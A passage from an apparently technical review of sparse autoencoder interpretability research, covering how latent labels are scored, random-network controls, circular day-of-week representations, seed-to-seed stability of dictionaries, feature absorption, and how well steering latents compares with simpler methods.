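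Llama described the latent as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or shields one thing from another, when it was given the passages that activated the latent most strongly. Its description was clumsier when the passages were sampled across the whole range of activation strengths, and also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television show *Buffy*.

To score a description, a judge model receives it together with a mixture of passages. In the main comparisons, the latent was active in 100 of these passages, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and inactive in another 100. In the detection test, the judge decides whether each passage activates the latent. In the fuzzing test, some words are marked, and the judge decides whether the marks are in the right places. Guessing gives about 0.5 on either test.

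The neat description of the buffer latent scored 0.74 on detection and 0.80 on fuzzing, while the clumsy one scored 0.93 and 0.95. The latent apparently responds to the spelling "buff" at least as much as to the concept, which would not have been clear from its strongest activations.

Sampling widely can also hide a pattern. For a latent that responds to food and leftovers, a description based on the passages that activated it most strongly scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. A description based on the wider sample vaguely mentioned prepositions, articles and words of possession, and scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing.

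For a dictionary of 131,000 latents trained on Gemma 2 9B, the latents' descriptions had median scores of 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, compared with 0.51 for random descriptions. About a quarter of the latents scored above 0.85 on detection, and another quarter below 0.63. Researchers have not agreed on what score makes a description good. Judging by these scores, most descriptions contain some real information, but only a minority reliably predict where the latent is active.

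### What a good score can hide

Testing a latent's label on equal numbers of passages that do and don't activate the latent makes the label look more precise than it would be in ordinary text. Suppose a judge using the label recognises 90% of the passages that activate the latent and rejects 90% of the others, for a score of 0.9. If only one passage in 1,000 activates the latent, then in a million passages the judge would accept 900 of the 1,000 that activate it and 99,900 of the 999,000 that don't. Fewer than 1% of the accepted passages would activate the latent.

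Using randomly chosen passages as negative examples also makes it hard to notice that a label is too broad. The label "food" is enough to distinguish passages that activate a latent for leftovers from passages about tax law, but it would work just as well for a latent that responds to every kind of meal. Paulo and colleagues suggest choosing negative examples from passages that activate a similar latent. They cite earlier work in which many labels could not be used to distinguish similar latents.

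Some labels are broad because they combine unrelated things. Marcílio-Jr and Eler used GPT-5 mini to label the latents of SmolLM2, and one description covered file extensions such as "yml", the M in "M.V.P." and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". Either the latent is polysemantic or GPT-5 mini wrote an overly broad description for passages with little in common.

Weak activations are easy to neglect when labelling a latent. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the passages that activated a latent most strongly were less accurate on passages that activated it more weakly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower interpretability scores on randomly selected fragments than on a mixture of random and strongly activating ones, though SAE latents still scored higher than the baselines.

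*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, uses 14 passages per latent: ten random ones, two that activate it most strongly, and two sampled in proportion to activation strength. If none of the random passages activates the latent, a judge that predicted no activation for all 14 would be right 71% of the time. An accuracy of 80% is only about nine points better than that.

The two tests used by Paulo and colleagues can also give different results. One latent's label, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The judge could recognise the right kind of word when it was marked, but could not tell which sentences activated the latent.

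Average scores also leave out latents that are too rare to test. About 15% of the Gemma latents were never active in the 10-million-token sample of 256-token passages. *DLM-Scope* (2026), which applies SAEs to language models that generate text by repeated denoising, excludes latents with fewer than about 15 activations in 5 million tokens. When labelling latents, Llama was given only 32 tokens at a time, so it could miss a latent that tracks something over several paragraphs.

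A low score may also result from a poor label rather than an uninterpretable latent. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) therefore proposes tests that need no label. One is intruder detection, in which the judge sees several passages that activate the latent and one that does not, and has to pick out the one that does not. Faruqui and colleagues used the same idea on word vectors in 2015.

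Some latents are hard to describe from the inputs that activate them because they mainly affect what the model writes next. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma produce words about reputation, although the label based on its inputs scored only 0.6 on detection. Describing such a latent properly requires changing its value and observing the output.

### From striking examples to public dictionaries

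The early studies relied more on memorable examples than on scores. In 2023 Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, while many of the SAE latents appeared to have a single subject. In 2024, as Shu and colleagues recount, Anthropic found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet for excessive praise, which activated strongly on phrases such as "a generous and gracious man". OpenAI found one in GPT-4 for the idea that people have flaws. These examples showed that SAEs could find abstract subjects in commercial models, but could not show how typical such latents were.

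Researchers outside those companies can now study public dictionaries, including Llama Scope, which covers Llama 3.1 8B, and the Gemma and Qwen suites of 2025 and 2026. Paulo and colleagues published labels for several dictionaries together with Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tests whether SAE latents separate concepts better than the original model's neurons, using five datasets with Gemma 2 2B and DeepSeek-R1. For each neuron or latent, the paper compares its activation distributions for two concepts. The score uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 if they do not overlap.

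The separability of two concepts can be measured by the Jensen-Shannon distance between a unit's activations on each. Counting only whether the unit is active, the distance is about 0.17 for a neuron active on 60% of the words about sport and 40% of the words about music. It is about 0.87 for a latent active on 90% of the words about sport and none about music. Fereidouni and colleagues found higher separability in SAEs than in the base models. Paulo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing labels for SAE latents with labels for neurons. The latents' labels scored significantly higher, even when they counted only the most active neurons on each token.

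The comparison supports the claim that SAEs reduce the mixing found in neurons, at least for the concepts that people labelled. Higher separability does not prove that a latent has only one meaning. The latent for sport could also respond to cookery, and a dataset containing only sport and music would not reveal it.

### Readable latents in random networks

A latent can have an accurate label even if the language model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of these models with random weights. For their controls, Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE.

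Heap and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 latents from each SAE, then scored the labels by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest Pythia model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest. The latter result fits Anthropic's 2023 finding that label scores could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

Another control helps explain the overlap. When Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, label scores fell almost to chance. In an ordinary random network, each token always starts from the same vector, and later layers preserve much of that information.

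For a linear layer, the argument is simple. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, multiplying it by a matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

Only the atoms change, and the sparse code z stays the same, so an SAE may find a latent for the word "click" both before and after a random layer. Toy experiments suggested that random nonlinear layers can also make activations sparser, but Heap and colleagues left open which effect matters more in transformers.

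The latents in trained and random networks differed in how many tokens activated them. Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, which is 0 bits if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the latents became more abstract. In the random networks, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way, so most of their latents responded to one or a few tokens.

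Entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction. A latent that responds to "bank" only when the passage is about rivers would have an entropy of 0, even though recognising that sense requires context.

When a latent in a random network has a readable label, the label correctly describes a regularity in the text that the activations still contain. Training did not create that latent, so even in a trained network, an accurate label such as "click" is weak evidence that the model has learned anything about clicking. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs on trained models find only such regularities. They recommend comparing each result with one from a random network, as researchers have done for chess, where SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

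### Days and months in a circle

A list of separate latents can also leave out how they relate to one another. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE atoms that point in similar directions and rebuilt the activations using one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week lay in a circle in calendar order when the activations were rebuilt from one group. Other groups produced the same pattern for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

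Engels and colleagues count a structure as truly multi-dimensional if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A combination of colour and size does not qualify when the two are independent, because each can have its own axis. A circle does qualify, because its coordinates x = cos θ and y = sin θ are uncorrelated when all angles are equally common but are still dependent, since x = 1 forces y to be 0. Rotating the axes does not remove this dependence, because a circle looks the same after any rotation.

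To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. When they moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average, Mistral's answer changed accordingly. In early layers, this had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation.

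A circle alone is weaker evidence, because GPT-2 also has circles but correctly answered only 8 of the questions about days and 10 of the questions about months.

### Whether the circle is continuous

If the days of the week lie on a circle, the points between Monday and Tuesday may also have a meaning, such as late Monday night. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested the idea more directly in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) and concluded that the days behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle.

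The first experiment moved activations in equal steps around the circle of days in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. An earlier study had found smooth changes, but it altered activations close to the output, where few layers remained to turn a gradual change into a sudden one.

They then looked for content that might fill the gaps between days on the circle. Clock times changed the activations almost entirely in directions outside the circle's plane. Within that plane, they moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours. A change of equal size along the direction for early and late times shifted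 the prediction by one to two hours.

Activations from prompts that were uncertain about the day did not fill the gaps between days either. As prompts became less certain whether a flight left on Monday or Tuesday, the activation mostly stayed in the direction of one day and moved towards the centre. Activations from ordinary web text also did not fill the gaps, once Gupta and colleagues had removed the shift that each context gave to all seven days.

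These results weaken a standard counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis, because seven directions, each with its own strength, describe seven spokes well. But this description omits the calendar order, which the model may need for arithmetic. The directions are also only about 51 degrees apart, far from the nearly perpendicular arrangement usually assumed in superposition.

The evidence for separate states is not conclusive. Gupta and colleagues interpret low sensitivity to small changes as a sign that an activation is typical of the model, but acknowledge that the cause of this pattern is unclear. Part of the sevenfold pattern came from the model's scores for the names of the days. Days of the week are already distinct, so the result may not apply to quantities that vary continuously, such as colour.

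### Covering a curve with latents

In 2025, Anthropic researchers described how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break, which helps it predict when to start a new line. Activations for successive counts lie along a curve. A family of latents covers this curve, and each latent responds to a limited range of counts that overlaps with its neighbours' ranges.

A circle shows why an SAE might learn such a family. Three atoms 120 degrees apart can reconstruct any point on it exactly, but most points need two active latents. If the dictionary has room for more atoms, the sparsity penalty favors placing many around the circle and using only the one nearest each point. Engels and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why atoms for one circle should form a group.

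Using one latent at a time leaves an error. For a point at an angle φ from its nearest atom on a circle of radius 1, the best latent value is cos φ and the squared error is sin² φ. With N evenly spaced atoms and all angles equally common, the average share of variance left unexplained is

½ − (N/4π) sin(2π/N).

The error is 6.4% for seven latents, 1.7% for 14 and 0.4% for 28. Doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter, so a dictionary could use many latents for one smooth quantity without ever representing it exactly.

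The remaining error contains information about position that the code lacks. Points 20 degrees to either side of an atom get the same code, with a single latent at 0.94, but their errors point in opposite directions. If the data occupied only seven points on the circle, seven latents would leave no error, so it matters whether Gupta and colleagues are right about the days of the week.

In a real SAE, the reconstruction error may combine imprecise positions on curves, features that have no latent, and values that the one-step encoder got wrong. How much each contributes cannot be determined from the total. The effect of the error also varies by layer. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that replacing residual-stream or MLP activations with SAE reconstructions did little harm in the first two layers, considerably more in the next three, and gradually less after that. They suggest that features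 mix more strongly in those three layers, but this is speculation.

### Asking the model for words

Language models can also describe the content of activations in words. In one method described by Paulo and colleagues, the model under study labels its own latents. Researchers ask it what a placeholder word means and insert a latent's activation at that word, so that the model's continuation describes the latent.

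Other methods need no dictionary. LatentQA, which Barez and colleagues cite, fine-tunes a language model to describe activations in words. In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues published work on verbalizable representations, whose content a model can put into words.

Fluent descriptions still need testing, since a model can produce a plausible but wrong description of an activation. Describing a whole activation does not separate the features within it. This approach would also miss any feature that has no words to describe it, such as the undiscovered chemical structure that Elhage and colleagues imagined inside AlphaFold.

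## Whether repeated training finds the same features

A latent with an accurate label may still be missing from a second dictionary trained on the same activations. The random seed affects how well a VAE separates known factors, and in an SAE it also affects which latents appear. If a language model has one definite set of features and SAEs find it, runs with different seeds should produce the same latents.

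### Matching two dictionaries

Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. To pair them, researchers compute the cosine similarity between every atom in one dictionary and every atom in the other. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose atom a has a similarity of 0.9 with x and 0.8 with y, while b has 0.8 with x and 0.1 with y. Both a and b are closest to x, but the algorithm pairs a with y and b with x, because 0.8 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.1.

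Every latent gets a partner, even if the two are dissimilar, so researchers count only pairs whose cosine similarity is above a threshold, usually 0.7. This is far above chance. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given latent's direction would have a similarity of only about 0.15. But the directions of two matched latents can still be about 45 degrees apart.

Some researchers count a latent as matched if its similarity to any atom in the other dictionary exceeds the threshold. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) lists both this rule and a stricter one that also matches the encoder vectors. Under the stricter rule, a latent is shared only if both matchings pair it with the same latent and both similarities exceed 0.7.

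### How much two seeds share

Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the strict rule in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of an MLP in Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

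Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So some latents must recur in nearly every run and others in almost none.

Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on detection. Its assigned partner, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to word fragments. Shared latents had higher label scores on average, but a single run evidently misses some interpretable latents.

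The overlap fell when the dictionary had more latents or more of them were active, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but doesn't give a universal list of the features a model uses.

### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to measure how often each latent recurs (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*). Using the looser rule, they called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. The table compares several designs, all with 16,384 latents.

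| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

The L1 penalty gave the most stable latents but the worst reconstruction. In the main TopK setting, longer training reduced the share of unstable latents until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

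Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Their labels more often described spelling, and 39% contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents. Removing unstable latents harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents.

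The unstable atoms of one run nevertheless lay in roughly the same subspace as those of another. This can happen if the data determine a subspace but not the directions inside it. Gerasimov and colleagues demonstrated this by planting 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 features almost every time. Latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, although the runs recovered a similar subspace.

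The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than this example suggests. The unstable atoms there had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones, so they still spanned much of the space. Some of the gap may arise because there were only about a fifth as many unstable atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism in the example may not explain every unstable latent.

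The share of stable latents collapsed in SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, even though labels could still score well. Agreement between seeds therefore distinguishes trained networks from random ones where label scores may not.

### Splitting and absorption

Changing the size of the dictionary can change the latents even when training works properly. A general latent may split into narrower ones, or it may stop activating where a specific latent is active, as in the earlier example of "starts with S" and "short".

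Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg follow one such case in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained TopK SAEs on embedding models, which convert a whole text into one vector. The table shows how often the latent for words beginning with "a" was active on words with each of four longer prefixes.

| Latents in dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
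| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The middle-sized dictionary had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and its general latent was mostly inactive on those words. The largest dictionary also had the specific latents, but its general latent was active on nearly all the words.

Peng and colleagues explain this with an example about pets. Suppose a model represents a dog as p + d and a cat as p + c, where p, d and c are perpendicular directions for "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one latent, the best atom is mostly p and is active for both animals. With two, the atoms p + d and p + c reconstruct each animal's representation using one active latent, and no latent represents pets in general. With three, the dictionary can contain p, d and c, but each animal needs two active latents. A tight limit on active latents therefore favours splitting. When Peng and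 colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, the dip in the general latent disappeared.

Even with a larger dictionary, reconstruction favours the three-atom answer only if the strengths of "pet" and "dog" vary independently. If the strengths are always equal, the single atom p + d is already exact, and separating it into p and d does not reduce the error.

Absorption probably isn't the main reason that different seeds produce different features. Paulo and Belrose point out that absorption increases with longer training and with fewer active latents, but that both changes also increase the overlap in features between seeds.

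### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries can be unstable even if the set of features, which they call atomic, is fixed. They assume that each activation is a sum of at most K of M features, with non-negative strengths, and that the feature directions are distinct enough that only one such sum produces each activation. They also assume that every combination of K features occurs, with strengths that vary freely.

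Their uniqueness theorem states that no other dictionary of the same size can then reproduce every activation exactly with at most K active atoms. No dictionary of any size can do so with fewer than K, and a dictionary with fewer than M atoms must sometimes use at least 2K. For example, a single atom for "tree beside a sidewalk" represents the two together with one active atom instead of two. But a tree on its own then needs a second atom to cancel the sidewalk, so it takes two atoms instead of one. The theorem does not cover dictionaries with spare latents or inexact reconstruction.

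The recovery principle also applies to dictionaries with fewer latents than the model has features. If a dictionary has m latents, K of which can be active at once, and its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, it approximately recovers every feature that is common enough relative to the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common. A larger dictionary leaves out fewer features, so it should keep the common ones and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its frequency rank, a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed to recover only twice as many features, though their simulations recovered many more than guaranteed.

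The basic version requires that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other. A further theorem allows a specific feature, such as "dog", to occur only with its general one, such as "pet", but it guarantees only that latents are active on the right inputs, not that their atoms point in the right directions. For instance, one run could represent "dog" by d and another by d − 1.2p, with a larger value on the "pet" latent to compensate. The two "dog" latents would be active on the same inputs, but the similarity between their atoms would be only 0.64, so a count based on atoms would not include this match.

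### Testing the theory

The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will reappear in all larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73% of Gemini's latents and 69% of Nemotron's had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Matching latents by their activations instead of their atoms gave 60% and 66%.

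Dictionaries trained on different collections of text should also share the features that are common to both collections. In pairs of dictionaries with 16,384 latents each, 26–59% of the latents matched. With principal components, most pairs had no matches, and the highest match rate was 15%. Some of the text collections overlapped, which probably raised the upper end of the range for dictionaries. Dictionaries of the two largest sizes were best at detecting known categories, such as countries and continents.

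These results are encouraging, but the prediction that "many" latents will match is vague. A low match rate would not clearly refute the theory, because any unmatched latent could be a mixture of features or a feature too rare to recover. The theory also predicts that more common latents are more likely to persist in larger dictionaries. This is a better test, and the prediction held in both embedding models.

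### More data and better codes

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the number of activations. They compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens of activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction approached the reference quickly, but the share of matched latents rose much more slowly under the strict rule:

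| SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |

Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct activations about equally well without having the same latents. But this experiment may not isolate the effect of data, because the number of training steps may also have differed. Five million activations, each used once in batches of 2,048, allow about 2,400 steps, compared with about 244,000 for the reference. Ghosh and colleagues describe the number of steps as fixed, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

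The runs may also have started from the same random weights. In two of the three ReLU matches that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries (2782, for instance), which would be very unlikely with different seeds. Shared starting weights alone can produce agreement, and *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the stability of archetypal SAEs to them.

Imprecise codes may also contribute to the disagreement. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replaced the one-step encoder with a search for the best code for each input, corrected the shrinkage from the L1 penalty, and discouraged similar atoms from being active together. In four vision and language settings, this raised agreement between atoms by 17.6% and between codes by 35.9%, relative to the average of six SAE designs. Better codes do not always help, however. The identifiable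 SAE used a similar approach, but its more thorough encoder made atoms less consistent on Pythia.

In synthetic data, Choi and colleagues found that methods whose runs agreed more also recovered the true atoms better (a correlation of 0.90). But the features in that data occurred independently. When features occur together, several runs could mistakenly combine them in the same way.

### Whether the results conflict

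The 30% from Llama comes from comparing two seeds, while the roughly 70% from the embedding models comes from comparing a small dictionary with larger ones. Peng and colleagues also compared pairs of seeds for Gemini, which allows a more direct comparison with the Llama result.

| Source | Activations | Latents | Matched across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 512 | 92% |
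| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | 87% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 residual stream | 16,384 | about 75% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | 54% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, MLP | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,072 | 30% |

At 32,768 latents, the gap is only 12 percentage points, and Paulo and Belrose's strict rule may explain part of it. I see little conflict between the measurements. Paulo and Belrose say that SAEs diverge as they grow, and for Gemini the share of matched latents did fall with size, but the number of matched latents rose from 470 to 17,856, as the recovery principle predicts.

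Most of the loss of matches between dictionaries of different sizes also occurs between seeds at the same size. Of the latents in the 32,768-latent Gemini dictionary, 48% had matches in both larger dictionaries, while 54% had matches in a dictionary of the same size trained with another seed.

The remaining differences are harder to assess. An embedding model gives one vector per text, while the other SAEs used a vector for every token, so they may have had more of the spelling patterns that were unstable in GPT-2. For the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary, raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 left 72% of the latents with a match, compared with 87% after a change of seed. A dictionary with too few active latents can be wrong in the same way on every run, so the number that gives the most agreement is not necessarily the right one.

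### An experiment to separate the explanations

Training runs with different seeds could find different features because small dictionaries have room for only some of the features, because the data leave some directions undetermined, or because training stops short of the best solution. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training SAEs on the residual stream of one language model, which Peng and colleagues name as a natural next test. The researchers would use several seeds for each combination of dictionary size, number of active latents and amount of training, then match all the dictionaries by both atoms and activations.

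The most informative comparison would track latents of equal frequency as the dictionary grows. If seeds disagree because the dictionary is too small, a latent active on, say, one token in 10,000 should match across seeds more often in larger dictionaries, provided enough latents can be active. If the data leave some directions undetermined, some latents should remain unmatched at every dictionary size, even when the runs have equally low error and their unmatched atoms span the same subspace. If training is the cause, longer training or a better search for the codes should reduce both the error and the disagreement between seeds.

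## Whether changing or using a feature works as its label says

A latent can have an accurate label and reappear in every training run without having the effect its label suggests. The label describes when the latent is active, which depends on the encoder, while the effect depends on the latent's atom and on what later layers do with it. As in the transcoder calculation, a latent has no direct effect on a later part of the model that reads a direction perpendicular to its atom. A latent could be active on every French sentence while the model's output language depends on another direction that also tends to be present in French text.

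The same problem affects probes, which are classifiers trained on activations. Probing studies from 2016 to 2019 found many kinds of information in activations, but Barez and colleagues caution that researchers must still consider what they can conclude from its presence.

### A latent that tracks failure without causing it

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 prompts they wrote. In a typical prompt, John and Mary go somewhere and John gives an object to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". The model was right 79.7% of the time. They then compared the values of 24,576 latents on failed and successful prompts. The latent that differed most was labelled "cryptographic keys", and its average value was about 56 times higher on the failures.

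The latent was active almost only on the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of those and on only 19 of the other 255. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the latent at every token of the 45 prompts, the number of correct answers fell from three to two. This is evidence against the idea that the encryption sense of "keys" interferes with the choice of name.

This result shows that removing one latent at one layer does not repair the failure, but the broader explanation could still be correct. At least nine other latents separated failures from successes almost as well, and they may carry the same information. Earlier layers may also have already caused the failure.

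### What an intervention can prove

To change a latent without disturbing anything else, researchers usually keep the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Changing latent i, which has the atom dᵢ, from its value zᵢ to a new value v then replaces the activation h with

h + (v − zᵢ)dᵢ.

Removal sets v to zero to test whether the model's performance depends on the latent's contribution on inputs where the latent is active. If performance falls, researchers still need a control, because removing any vector of similar length might lower it somewhat. If performance stays the same, the model may have a second copy of the information.

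Adding the atom, or setting v to a high value, tests whether the direction is enough to produce a behaviour. Success does not show that the model normally produces the behaviour this way. Researchers often use values well above any that occur in ordinary text, and the model may react unusually to them.

Swapping replaces zᵢ with the value from another input. It tests a more specific prediction, that the output should change to match the other input. Mistral's answers did this when Engels and colleagues moved one day of the week to another's place on the circle. The new value is also one the model might encounter.

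None of these tests shows by itself that an atom corresponds to a single feature. If an atom has a component of 0.8 along the direction for sentiment and 0.6 along the direction for tense, adding it changes both, and an experimenter who measures only sentiment will report a success without noticing the change in tense.

### Predicting the effect from the weights

Some of a latent's effects can be predicted without running any text through the model. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat each latent as something that reads from the residual stream through its encoder vector and writes to it through its atom. They make three kinds of comparison:

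- The encoder vector's dot products with the model's input vectors for tokens show which tokens should activate the latent.
- The atom's dot products with the output vectors show which next tokens it should make more likely.
- Passing the atom through the query and key matrices of the next attention layer shows how it should affect which earlier tokens the model attends to.

Liu and Deng call a latent "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the latents in Gemma 2 met all three conditions when judged by the tokens they promote. The exact share means little because Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median for one layer, but the pattern across layers is more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no latents in early layers promoted a coherent group of tokens, but more than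 half of those in the last layer did. Latents that responded to a coherent group of input tokens were common in early layers and nearly absent after the first third of the model.

The predictions were tested by setting latents to zero on the prompts that activated them most. Removing a semantic latent changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a non-semantic latent with an atom of similar length changed it by 0.02 to 0.13. Latents identified from the weights as important for attention also affected attention far more than matched controls did.

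Part of the result for tokens follows from arithmetic, because whatever a latent adds to the residual stream can reach the output directly. The attention results are more interesting because a latent may help direct attention without promoting any recognisable word, and a label written from the passages that activate it would omit this role. The experiment covers only each latent's strongest prompt, so weaker activations could have different effects.

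*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Dana Arad and co-workers that the latents that detect a concept in the input are different from those that control it in the output.

### Changing one concept at a time

Mueller and colleagues tested whether concepts that have separate latents can also be changed separately. They generated about 383,000 sentences with four known properties: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could control how strongly any two properties were correlated. They then trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

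The SAEs did well by the usual scores. DCI disentanglement was high, so most latents carried information about only one concept. Completeness was low because each concept was spread over many latents, and classifiers kept improving until they could use at least ten latents.

For each value of a concept, such as "past tense", the researchers then chose the latent that seemed to contribute most to it and set that latent to five times its highest value in the training data. Probes on the model's last layer measured how the log-odds of every concept changed. The selectivity of a latent is

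|change in its own concept| / Σ |change in each unrelated concept value|.

Steering moved the intended concept in the right direction, but it also changed others. With nearly uncorrelated training data, average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33. A value of 0.3 means that the changes in the seven to nine unrelated values added up to more than three times the intended change. On average, each unrelated value would have changed by about 40% as much as the target, which is a large side effect. The best latents were much more selective, with scores of up to 1.21. Strongly correlating two concepts in the training data did not clearly increase the interference.

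Steering two latents at once had almost exactly the effect of adding their separate effects together. In the reported comparisons, this simple sum explained 93–100% of the variance. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the latents act on separate subspaces even though they are not independent. The first part of this conclusion seems too strong. If a probe takes the dot product of w with the activation, then adding atoms a and b changes its output by

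w·a + w·b,

whether or not a and b overlap. Additive effects show that the model responds almost linearly to these changes. They make combined edits predictable, but do not show that the subspaces are separate.

The experiment tested only four concepts, using simple generated sentences and very strong interventions, so the amount of interference may differ in ordinary use. It still shows that a high disentanglement score does not guarantee selective control.

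### Comparisons with simpler methods

Even an imperfect latent could be useful if no other method worked better. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with other ways of detecting and steering concepts in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each of four layers, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE latents and had GPT-4o mini write texts with and without each concept.

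Detection was scored by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random text containing the concept above a random text without it. For steering, each model answered ordinary instructions while a method pushed it towards the concept. GPT-4o mini rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

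3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero.

The simplest alternative, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single direction for both detection and steering. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training small additions to its weights. The table gives averages over the four layers.

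| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
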